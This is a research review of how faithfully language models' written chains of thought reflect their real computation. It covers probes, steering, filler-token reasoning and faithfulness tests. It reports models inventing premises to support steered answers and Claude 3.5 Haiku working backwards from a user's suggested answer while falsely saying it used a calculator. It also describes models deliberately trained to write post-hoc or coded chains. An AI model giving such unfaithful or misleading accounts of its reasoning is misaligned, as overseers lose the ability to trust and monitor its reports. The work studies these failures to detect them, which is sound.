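Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, looked for the final answer in the activations at the last token before the chain, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They used five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions of four kinds:

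- Does a sentence contain an anachronism, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima?
- Does a statement follow from a few premises about the order of objects?
- Is a sentence about sport plausible?
- Is an action socially acceptable?

For each model and task, they took 500 training questions and averaged the activations separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The probe is the difference between the two averages,

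w = μ_yes − μ_no.

A new question gets a high score if its activations point in the same direction as w. The researchers report the AUC, the chance that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

They also replaced the chain with dots or with a version that implied the wrong answer, using 50 correctly answered questions per model and task. The table gives the average gain in accuracy from writing a chain, and the range across the five models for the other measures.

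| Task | Gain from chain (points) | Probe AUC | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by a wrong chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | −0.2 | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 9.4 | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On anachronisms and social questions, the probe could predict the final answer almost perfectly before the model wrote anything. It did worst on logical deduction, the task most like reasoning from a rule base. Cox and colleagues attribute this to the models working out those answers during the chain of thought.

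That explanation fits the averages better than the individual models. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from its chain (24 points), yet its answers were the easiest to predict. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing from its chain, and its answers were the hardest to predict. The smaller model got only 62% right and sampled its words with some randomness, so many of its answers may have been nearly random and impossible for any probe to predict. Dots also changed only 2% of its correct answers. A weak probe result is therefore not evidence that a model needs its chain.

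In the anachronism results, by contrast, the answer could be predicted almost perfectly from the models' activations before they wrote any reasoning. An incorrect chain of reasoning still changed that answer in more than half of cases. The models seem to have had an early answer, but one that the written reasoning could override.

### Pushing towards the other answer

To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered it towards the wrong answer. At every token after the prompt, they replaced the activations x at one layer with

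x + αw,

and raised the strength α in steps until the output became unreadable.

This flipped the answer in more than half of the cases. That figure alone is weak evidence, because a model so disrupted that it was guessing would also get yes-or-no questions wrong half the time. When the pushes were the same size but in random directions, the flip rate leveled off at around 50%. But pushing along the probe direction flipped more answers than random pushes in every comparison, and the gap was widest for the two largest models, which random pushes affected least.

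GPT-5-mini then classified the chains that led to the flipped answers. Some had true premises that did not support the conclusion (non-entailment). For example, one model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. Others relied on an invented premise (confabulation). When asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate, a model steered towards "yes" equated it with whistleblowing and called it commendable.

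In a random sample of 200 chains, GPT-5-mini had labelled 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, 47 as confabulations, 40 as non-entailments and 5 as sound. When the researchers had it classify the sample again, the new labels matched the originals for 81.5% of the chains. Chains with both faults became more common as the push got stronger.

The confabulations are the most informative cases because the steps changed to fit the new answer. If the answer and the chain only shared a cause, changing the model's internal answer would not change the steps. However, w may not represent an answer. When Cox and colleagues looked at which words w makes more likely, they found general concepts such as "impossible". Pushing a model towards "impossible" might change which facts it recalls, and the chain would then be an accurate account of reasoning from those altered facts.

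*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs*, an ICML 2026 study of multiple-choice questions, finds a similar signal even earlier. In models from three families, the last few tokens of each option and the delimiter after it encode how likely that option is to be correct, so the models start to evaluate the options while still reading the question. Steering the models along the direction of this signal made them invent chains of thought supporting the option the researchers had chosen. The study found less post-hoc reasoning on questions that need step-by-step mathematics, which is consistent with the weaker performance of Cox and colleagues' probes on logical deduction.

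### Easy and hard questions for reasoning models

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the answer through the much longer chains of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. They used MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the broad MMLU exam, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At many points in each chain, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

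- A probe read the activations up to that point. It had to learn which tokens to give weight to, because probes that read a single token did little better than chance.
- The model itself had to stop and answer.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer it indicated, if any.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning of the chain, while Gemini could not tell the answer until much later. On GPQA, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call a chain performative if the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it were still deciding. They measure this by comparing how fast the probe and the text reader improve:

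performativity = average of |change in probe accuracy − change in reader accuracy|.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On hard questions, the gap almost disappears for R1 but only falls by about half for GPT-OSS, so difficulty doesn't fully explain it. Model size also matters. On the same MMLU questions, the answer was readable earlier in the full R1, with 671 billion parameters, than in smaller models trained on its outputs. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion, the accuracy of reading the answer started near chance.

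In one MMLU example, R1 had to choose the meaning of the term "New World Order" from four options. The probe gave R1's eventual answer a probability of over 90% before the chain began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. In 215 of 522 MMLU chains, the probe's confidence stayed above 90% from start to finish.

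A text reader will always lag behind the probe if a chain checks every option before naming one, so the gap alone is not evidence that the chain is misleading. Stopping the chain early is a better test of how much the later steps contribute, and it showed that most answers didn't need them but a few did. Stopping R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and taking the probe's answer kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens.

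Boppana and colleagues also checked whether expressions of doubt and sudden realisations were performative. They occurred in 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% otherwise, which suggests they often reflect real uncertainty. Reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe's prediction in R1's MMLU chains, but tended to come before one in GPT-OSS.

### Readable, used and final

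An answer that a probe can read may have no effect on what the model does. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small open-weight models multiple-choice questions with a hint, and kept only the reasoning chains that didn't mention the hint. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, a probe at the end of the chain identified the hinted option at least 86% of the time. Its accuracy stayed high even when the model had rejected the hint and chosen another option.

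Probes can do better if they are trained to detect the hint's effect. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to predict whether a model would switch to the hinted option. Probes applied before the chain began were about as accurate as GPT-5 nano was after reading the whole chain, and probes applied at the end of the chain were more accurate. GPT-5 nano is a small model, so a stronger one might match the probes.

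Steering partly answers the objection that the model may not use an answer that can be read from inside it. It shows that the direction can change the answer, but not that the model relies on that direction without steering. Cox and colleagues also steered at every token, including the ones that state the answer. In the example about limes, steering may simply have made "No" more likely at the end, without any answer having been fixed beforehand. To separate these effects, researchers would have to stop steering before the model states its answer.

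The results also don't carry over well to reasoning models. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, the probe's AUC was above 0.9 only on anachronisms. Even there, steering flipped hardly any more answers than random pushes did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on the text of their chains of thought.

A probe may also detect a first guess that the chain later corrects. Boppana and colleagues give an example where R1 had to predict the output of a line of Python 3. The probe initially predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, the chain identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Someone who stopped the chain at 90% would have mistaken the first guess for a settled answer.

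Steering throughout the chain doesn't resolve this objection, because it keeps working against any correction. A more informative test would be to steer only at the last token before the chain and then let the model continue without steering. If the model still reached the wrong answer, the early state would have determined the result. If it corrected itself, the early answer would have been only a guess.

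### Backward chaining in a small transformer

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) traced a whole procedure by which a model works out its answer, which probes for the answer don't show. The model was a transformer small enough to analyze this way, with six layers and 1.2 million parameters. Each input describes a tree of 16 numbered points by listing its links in random order, followed by a goal and the root. The model had learned to write the path from the root to the goal, and it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

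The task resembles a rule base in which every rule has one condition. A link from 5 to 12 works like the rule "if 5, then 12", and the root is the only fact. The model can't write notes before it outputs the next point, so it must work out in a single pass which branch leads to the goal.

Suppose the root is 3, the goal is 12, and the tree contains the links 3→8, 3→6, 8→5, 8→2, 5→12 and 5→9. The mechanism that Brinkmann and colleagues found would choose the first step like this:

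1. Layer 1 combines the two ends of every link, so that the position of 12 in the list now also holds the information that 12 comes from 5. It also copies the goal, 12, to the last position, where the model will produce its output.
2. Layer 2 searches for the link that ends in 12, finds 5→12 and adds 5 to the last position.
3. Layer 3 searches for the link that ends in 5 and adds 8.
4. Layer 4 searches for the link that ends in 8 and finds 3, the current point. The next step from 3 is therefore 8, and the model writes "8".

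For the next step, the model repeats the procedure with 8 as the current point. This is backward chaining, but the finished path runs forward, from 3 to 12. A reader can't tell from the written order that the model found the steps in reverse.

The first layer only prepares the links, and each later layer can climb one link. With L layers, the model can therefore climb at most L − 1 links in a pass, or five in this case.

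Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by causal scrubbing, a strict form of patching. If layer 3 really stores the point two links above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same point there. They swapped such outputs and calculated how much of the model's performance survived,

(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random),

where each L is the average error of the altered model, of random guessing and of the original model, respectively. The result was close to 100% for paths of up to five links.

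For longer paths, the model uses other positions in the input, such as commas, as working memory. While the last position climbs from the goal, these positions climb from other points in the tree, and the later layers join the pieces. If one piece runs from B to the goal and another from A to B, joining them gives a path from A to the goal. Replacing the contents of these positions had no effect on paths of up to four links, very little effect on paths of five, and a large effect on longer ones. The last two layers also favour branches that don't end immediately, which improves the model's guess when the search falls short.

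Climbing a tree is easier than most backward chaining because every point has only one parent. The model never has to choose between two rules with the same conclusion or prove two conditions at once. It works upwards because going down would require a choice at every fork. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same task with a model that writes out its steps instead of using extra layers. That model also has to find the path from the goal to the root first, and then reverse it.

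Brinkmann and colleagues say it is unclear whether large language models use a similar mechanism. Their model saw only number tokens, with different tokens for the two ends of a link, and they analysed it only on lists that started with the links furthest from the root. The result still shows that ordinary training can produce backward inference inside a network without the network writing out any of the steps.

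### Working back from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues found a different kind of backward step in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for a calculation that involves multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and added that a person had worked out the result by hand and got 4. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly. It gave the value as 0.8, which multiplied by 5 makes 4. (The true cosine is about 0.755, if the angle is in radians.)

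In the attribution graph, features for the suggested answer, 4, and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 led to features for dividing by 5, which led to the output "8" after the decimal point. Suppressing any of these groups of features made Haiku less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku consistently wrote a chain that ended at the new one.

For comparison, Haiku was also given a problem it can do, the square root of 0.64. The graph shows it computing the square root of 64, and it always reached the right answer whatever the person suggested, though with some second-guessing. In a third case, Haiku had to find the cosine without a suggestion. It wrote that it was using a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph shows no sign of real calculation.

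The path-finding model and Haiku both start from the end. The path-finding model uses links from the input to find a chain that leads to the goal, and the path counts only because it connects to the root. Haiku instead uses the suggested answer as a premise. It divides 4 by 5, which correctly gives the value the cosine would need for the result to be 4. But Haiku presents 0.8 as the actual value of the cosine, without calculating the cosine or checking the figure against it.

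The same distinction applies to rule bases. To prove "Anne is smart", backward chaining checks whether Anne is young, finds no support for it and stops without a proof. A model that rationalises the answer "true" would also work out that Anne needs to be young, but would then write "Anne is young" as if it were a fact. Backward chaining is an inference because it ends with a look-up that can fail.

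The cosine case is a single, somewhat artificial prompt, and the researchers already suspected what they would find. Their method doesn't trace why attention goes where it does, so they can't explain why Haiku used the suggestion. The case shows that this kind of rationalisation happens, but not how often.

### Decoding computation across filler tokens

A model that computes over filler tokens, as Pfau and colleagues' small transformers learned to do, produces no chain of reasoning to read. *Reading Between the Dots* found the largest gain for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on short systems of equations, where filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%.

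The researchers used the logit lens to see what happens at the filler positions. This method converts an activation from the middle of the network into the token the network would produce if it stopped there. If the question asks for the atomic number of tungsten (74) plus that of carbon (6), the first number typically appears at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got such a question wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

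The researchers then patched the filler positions to test whether the answer depends on these values. They took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, and moved the stored contents of the dots from one question to the other. The first question's answer typically ranked 96th among the possible outputs for the second question before the patch and 11th after it, and in 13% of cases the model then gave that answer. On questions with two facts, replacing only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93% of the effect of replacing all the filler. The model therefore uses the values that the logit lens finds, but it must also have other ways to reach the answer, since most patches didn't make it give the other question's answer.

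These readings relied on knowing which numbers to look for. The researchers also built a procedure that doesn't:

1. Apply the logit lens at every filler position and every layer in the second half of the network.
2. Subtract each token's average across all questions, to remove tokens that show up regardless of the content.
3. Add up what remains and keep the 50 strongest tokens.
4. Give this list to another language model, without the question or the answer, and ask what the first model was computing.

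On questions the models had answered correctly, the intermediate values were among the top two candidates in 35% to 85% of cases without the last step. With the better of two Claude models as the interpreter, the figure rose to between 82% and 94%. The interpreter gets much of its advantage from related words in the list, such as fragments of element names. When the researchers left only the numbers in the list, its accuracy on two-fact questions for DeepSeek V3 fell from 82% to 36%.

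All of these tasks have intermediate values that can be expressed as a single word or number, and nobody had trained the models to hide those values. The procedure might miss a plan or an intention, and it can't detect anything the logit lens doesn't convert into words. It also requires access to the activations, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as Claude, Gemini or GPT.

The same measurements allow a rare direct comparison of hidden and written steps. When DeepSeek V3 solved the equations over dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same layer order as when it answered immediately, but spread over more positions. When it wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. On this task, the written steps therefore seem to follow the computation as it happens instead of reporting a finished one. The comparison rests on results averaged over 500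 questions, and the researchers don't claim it proves that the two procedures differ.

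## Checking the tests where the truth is known

Tests that plant a hint, edit a chain or use a probe can suggest that a chain is unfaithful. But nobody knows how an ordinary model really reached its answer, so nobody can tell whether the test is right. To check the tests, researchers can use questions with a known proof, for which a program can work out exactly which changes should alter the answer. They can also train or edit a model so that they know how it reasons, then see whether a test detects that reasoning.

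### Parsing a chain into logical steps

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, introduced PrOntoQA, the dataset that Kazemi and colleagues later used to test LAMBADA. They designed it so that a program can check every line of a chain. Each question has a single proof and comes from a small hierarchy of concepts, usually made-up ones such as "wumpus". One example with real words includes these sentences:

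- Fae is a cat.
- Each cat is a carnivore.
- Every carnivore is not herbivorous.
- Carnivores are mammals.

The model has to decide whether Fae is not herbivorous. The correct chain goes from "cat" to "carnivore" to "not herbivorous".

A simple grammar generates these sentences, so a program can apply it in reverse and turn each line of a model's chain back into a logical formula. It then classifies each step in three ways:

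- **Validity.** A step is strictly valid if it follows by the kind of inference that the correct proofs use, such as "Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, so Fae is a carnivore". It is broadly valid if it needs another kind, such as joining two rules into "Every cat is a mammal". Otherwise it is invalid, as when a model writes that every carnivore is a cat.
- **Atomicity.** A step is atomic if it takes exactly one inference. Going straight from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" takes two.
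- **Utility.** A step is misleading if its premises belong to the correct proof but its conclusion does not. "Fae is a mammal" is true, but it doesn't help to prove that Fae is not herbivorous.

Only the largest model tested, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, did better than chance. On five-step questions about made-up concepts, about 93% of its steps were strictly valid and about 6% were invalid. Its accuracy on these questions still fell to chance when the rules appeared in the reverse of the order used in the proof. In failed proofs, the first fault was far more often a misleading step than an invalid one. The model could draw inferences, but it often chose the wrong one when several were available. The longer it stayed off the correct path, the less likely it was to return. The findings were similar when the worked examples showed a search that backtracks after a wrong turn.

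In the example about Fae, the difficulty comes from working forward. Two rules apply once Fae is known to be a carnivore, but only one rule concludes "not herbivorous", so a backward search would find the proof directly.

Across 48 experiments, answer accuracy matched proof accuracy poorly when every step had to be strictly valid and atomic. It matched much better when Saparov and He also accepted skipped steps and broadly valid ones. They conclude that answer accuracy is a suitable measure of reasoning ability. But both accuracies are averages over whole experiments, so they can agree even if individual answers don't come from the proofs printed above them. An experimenter has to change the rule base to find out what the answer depends on.

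### An exact test on the Anne rule base

"Anne is quiet" has one proof. Anne is kind (F1) and cold (F2), kind and cold people are rough (R1), and rough people are quiet (R2).

If we delete F2, R1 no longer applies to Anne, and forward chaining derives neither "rough" nor "quiet". The correct label changes from "true" to "false" under the closed-world assumption, or to "unknown" under the open-world assumption. If we delete F3, "Bob is young", we lose only the conclusion that Bob is kind, so the answer about Anne must stay the same.

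The test needs both deletions. A model that calls every statement true will pass when we delete the fact about Bob but fail when we delete the fact about Anne, and a model that changes its answer whenever the rule base gets shorter will do the opposite.

Now suppose the rule base also contains R6, "Kind people are quiet". There are then two proofs:

P₁ = {F1, F2, R1, R2} and P₂ = {F1, R6}.

Deleting F2 breaks P₁ but leaves P₂ intact, so "true" is still the correct answer. A model that switches to P₂ gives the same answer as one that fails to detect the deletion. Reading the original chain doesn't distinguish these cases, because a model that wrote out P₁ may have relied on P₂.

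A sentence is essential only if every proof contains it. Here that leaves

P₁ ∩ P₂ = {F1}.

To repair the test, we can delete F1, or delete F2 and R6 together. ProofWriter records all the proofs of each provable statement, so a program can find the essential sentences. In rule bases with negation as failure, a deletion can also create a proof. If a rule requires someone to be "not young", deleting the fact that Anne is young may allow the rule to apply to her. The safest method is to run forward chaining again after every edit.

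The same problem arises outside logic. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) deletes one example at a time from 53 puzzles in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar language from sample sentences. In one puzzle, only one example contains the Pali word *hoti* ("is"), and deleting that example makes two questions unanswerable. In another, about Abawiri, the deleted example is redundant, so the puzzle can still be solved.

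### Reading the answer and the chain together

If the model writes a chain, the experimenter can check whether the chain changes along with the answer. The table assumes that "Anne is quiet" has only its original proof, that the model first answered "true" with a correct chain, and that the experimenter has sampled enough replies to rule out chance.

| Deleted fact | Chain | Answer | What it would mean |
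|---|---|---|---|
| Anne is cold | Finds no proof | No longer "true" | Both depend on the fact, as they should. The answer may come from the chain or from the same reasoning done internally. |
| Anne is cold | Finds no proof | Still "true" | The answer doesn't follow from the chain. The model probably used a shortcut. |
| Anne is cold | Still says she is cold | Still "true" | The model made up a premise. It may have reasoned from it or added it to support a fixed answer. |
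| Anne is cold | Still says she is cold | No longer "true" | The deletion affected the answer by a route that the chain doesn't show. |
| Bob is young | Same steps | Still "true" | This is correct, but a model that ignores the facts would do the same. |
| Bob is young | Same steps | No longer "true" | The answer depends on something irrelevant to the proof, such as the number of facts, and the chain leaves this out. |
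| Bob is young | Different steps | Still "true" | If the new steps are valid, the model may only have changed its wording. If not, the deletion disturbed the chain but not the answer. |

Even the ideal result, in which removing "Anne is cold" correctly changes both the chain and the answer, doesn't show that the model used the chain to reach its answer. To test this, an experimenter can restore the fact and give the model the chain it wrote without it. If the model still answers "true", it may have worked directly from the rule base, or it may have detected that the chain omits a fact. If its answer changes, the chain affected the answer.

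### What happened when researchers edited rule bases

Clark and colleagues had tested their model by deleting whole sentences from its rule bases. *RobustLR* (Sanyal, Liao and Ren, 2022) made smaller edits, changing the logic of a rule in the proof by a word or two. For example, if Charlie is tall, and a rule says that Erin is kind if Charlie is tall, then "Erin is kind" is true. Changing "tall" in the rule to "tall and round" makes the correct label "unknown", while changing it to "tall or round" leaves the label "true".

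They trained several models on rule bases with "and", "or" and "not", then measured their F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on new questions like those in training, but between 0.46 and 0.61 on sets of edited rule bases, where three computer science students scored 0.88. Negation caused the most trouble.

Much of RoBERTa's difficulty was in recognising that an edit had broken the proof. When the researchers removed all the "unknown" questions from training and testing, its score on the edited rule bases rose from 0.47 to 0.83. This rise is probably too large to be explained by guessing being easier with two labels than with three. Each rule base in this version had as many true statements as false ones, so the model couldn't improve its score by counting facts or rules, and the remaining errors must have another cause.

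Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, directly compared deleting essential rules with deleting redundant ones. Three small models, BERT, Qwen2 and TinyLlama, answered every question correctly both on the original rule bases and after a redundant rule was deleted. After an essential rule was deleted, they got everything right on only 25% to 29.5% of the rule bases. One wrong answer makes the whole rule base count as a failure, so the models may still have answered many questions correctly. All the rule bases also come from a single template, which makes it easy for a model to learn a fixed pattern of answers. GPT-4o did not show the same drop, scoring 78.9% on the original rule bases and 81.8% after an essential deletion.

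The researchers also added facts that contradict the rule base, and here the three small models scored zero. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers label every statement false once the rule base contains a contradiction, even unrelated ones. A model that doesn't know this convention will fail however well it reasons. One of GPT-4o's replies is more informative. It was given the facts A and not-B and the rule that A implies B. Its reasoning chain included a note that these were inconsistent, but the note had no visible effect on the conclusion. GPT-4o still concluded B because A implies B.

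### Models trained to write post-hoc chains

An experimenter with a known proof knows what the answer should depend on, but not what the model did. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models to misuse their chains of thought in known ways in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*. They started with OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open-weight reasoning model, and used three tasks: making a string of zeros and ones alternate with as few swaps as possible, calculating dates, and finding the largest connected area in a grid. They chose these tasks because another small model scored below 20% on them without a chain of thought and above 90% with one.

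Each task had 5,000 training examples of each type. A baseline model was trained on ordinary correct chains. The others were trained on altered examples, and a different measure detected each of these models.

| What the model learned to do | Training examples | Measure that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Write a post-hoc chain | The prompt gives the answer and asks for plausible reasoning, followed by a correct chain | Necessity: remove the chain |
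| Reason in code | A codebook replaces numbers and key words in a correct chain | Paraphrasability: reword the chain |
| Reason internally | A chain about a different task, followed by the right answer | Substantivity: swap in an irrelevant chain |

All three measures compare the probability of the model's answer before and after a change to the chain. For necessity, let p be the probability of the answer with the chain and q the probability without it. The score is

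necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q).

Necessity is zero if removing the chain makes no difference, and it approaches 1 as the answer becomes impossible without the chain. The post-hoc model's necessity fell further below its starting value as training went on, as the researchers had predicted. Rewording exposed the coded chains best early in training, and the signal later weakened. The coded and internal models were hard to train without losing accuracy, which may explain why some scores did not move as expected.

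The success with post-hoc chains is less impressive than it looks, because Liu and colleagues left the correct answer in the post-hoc model's prompt when they removed the chain to measure necessity. The model could copy the answer, so the chain was bound to look unnecessary. An untrained model might well get the same score with the same prompt, but that comparison is missing, though it would have been easy to make. The experiment shows that the measure responds when an answer is available without the chain, but not that it can detect an answer the model has worked out internally, which is the case that matters in practice.

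The formula also exaggerates small differences when the model is nearly certain. If the chain raises the probability of the answer from 10% to 50%, necessity is 0.54, but a rise from 99% to 99.9% gives 0.82. A model that could answer almost perfectly without its chain might therefore appear to depend on it heavily.

### One answer for two different reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, found a way to tell which explanation is faithful without training a model to write it. They edit a model to make two versions that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one version is edited to store the information that Rihanna is a researcher, and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should say no when asked whether she is a singer, but the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful only for the first version.

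A good measure should give the faithful explanation a higher score. Over a set of such pairs, its diagnosticity is

D = share of pairs in which score(faithful) > score(unfaithful).

They tested seven measures, including the four chain edits of Lanham and colleagues, on two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. The questions covered facts, analogies, counting and multi-step reasoning. All seven measures often failed to beat a random baseline. Measures that produce a continuous score did better than those that only label an explanation faithful or unfaithful, partly because a yes-or-no measure often labels both explanations the same, and the formula counts a tie as a failure.

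This is the most direct evidence that common faithfulness tests are unreliable, but the set-up may be unfair to some of them. In the main experiments, the researchers edited the model's knowledge by adding the new fact to its prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves instead of using the model's own. *Thought Branches* found that models often ignore sentences they did not write. For that reason alone, the answer may not change when a test edits such an explanation. The knowledge edits can also fail unnoticed. In one counting question, the edited model should count a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture, so the number of fruits stays at two. A model that ignored the edit would give the same answer, so the researchers also had to check how reliable the edits were.

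### Different tests, different verdicts

Tests that measure the same property should at least rank models in a similar order. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, with 100 questions per task. The table shows the share of explanations that count as faithful under each test for three of the models on e-SNLI.

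| Test | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 7B, chat version | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a word and see if the explanation mentions it | 65% | 52% | 58% |
| Plant a hint | 1% | 38% | 100% |
| Cut the chain short | 53% | 27% | 0% |
| Replace the chain with filler | 57% | 27% | 0% |
| Add a mistake | 58% | 18% | 0% |
| Reword the chain | 47% | 71% | 100% |

The chat version of LLaMA 2 looks more faithful than the original when we plant a hint or reword the chain, and less faithful on every other test. GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, hardly reacts to inserted text, so it scores 100% on every chain-of-thought test where an unchanged answer counts as faithful and 0% on every one where the answer is supposed to change. All three models were close to guessing on this task, so there was little real reasoning for their chains to reflect. A reader could still easily mistake their scores for information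 about faithfulness.

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together when its input changes. They consider this necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the answer and the explanation could come from different processes inside the model and still agree. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. It gets closer to the model's internal workings, but they say it also measures only self-consistency.

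Neither passing nor failing a test that edits the chain settles whether the chain is faithful, since even a post-hoc chain can be accurate. But such edits reveal more than whether outputs agree. If the answer changes when an experimenter changes only the chain, the chain had a causal effect on the answer, whatever else happened inside the model.

### Influence without disclosure

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured both how much a chain of thought influenced the model's answer and whether the same chain disclosed a planted hint. They recorded the probability of the model's final answer after each step. The hints were a professor's opinion or an answer in the metadata. The questions mostly tested common sense and general reasoning, where a chain of thought tends to improve accuracy only a little.

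A model's training affected how often the chain changed its answer. Models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary chat models and 24% for models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

Some of the models trained on R1's outputs wrote chains that never acknowledged the hint but raised the probability of the hinted answer step by step. These chains influenced the answer even though they left out one of its causes. By contrast, the reasoning model QwQ-32B sometimes wrote chains that acknowledged the hint although the hinted answer was already highly probable before the first step. A hint test would count these QwQ-32B chains as faithful, while a test that cuts them short would suggest that they were post-hoc.

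The rise in probability often came at the very end of the chain. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the model needed the whole chain. The rise could also occur because the last step states the answer, since Garcia found that small models tend to copy a stated answer. Removing that statement would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Shared concepts and their effects

Measurements inside the model don't agree any better. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's internal state when it answers directly with its state when it answers after a chain of reasoning. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and treats each feature as a concept.

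They first measured how far the two sets of active features overlap. They then removed the shared features from the direct run and recorded the drop in the probability of the answer,

Δp = p(answer) − p(answer without the shared features).

In five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, the overlap was generally high but only weakly related to the effect of removing the shared features. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median effect, compared with 50% expected by chance. Removing the same number of other features had much less effect, so the shared features did matter to the answer.

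Wang and colleagues also compared Δp with older measures, using one model and one dataset. The correlation was about 0.10 with the chain edits, 0.25 with the method that makes a model forget a step, and 0.30 with a measure based on circuit tracing. They consider these low values unsurprising because each method tests something different. The 0.30 may even indicate disagreement, because a higher score on the circuit measure means a less faithful chain. Unless they reversed that measure's sign, chains that score as more faithful on one measure tend to score as less faithful on the other.

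Their results conflict more clearly with those of Lanham and colleagues on the three tests both groups used. AOC, the area over the curve from the experiments that cut chains short, is higher when the answer depends more on the chain.

| Test | AOC, chain cut short | Average Δp, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.92 |

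The order is exactly reversed, and it is the same for the other four models that Wang and colleagues tested. The two groups used very different models, so their numbers are not comparable. The order reverses because the probability of a direct answer can fall far only if it starts high. Δp is therefore largest on questions that the model can answer without a chain, where cutting the chain changes little. Wang and colleagues read a high Δp as a sign of faithfulness, while Lanham and colleagues would suspect a post-hoc chain. Both could be right about the same chain if it accurately gives the grounds for an answer that the model had already reached.
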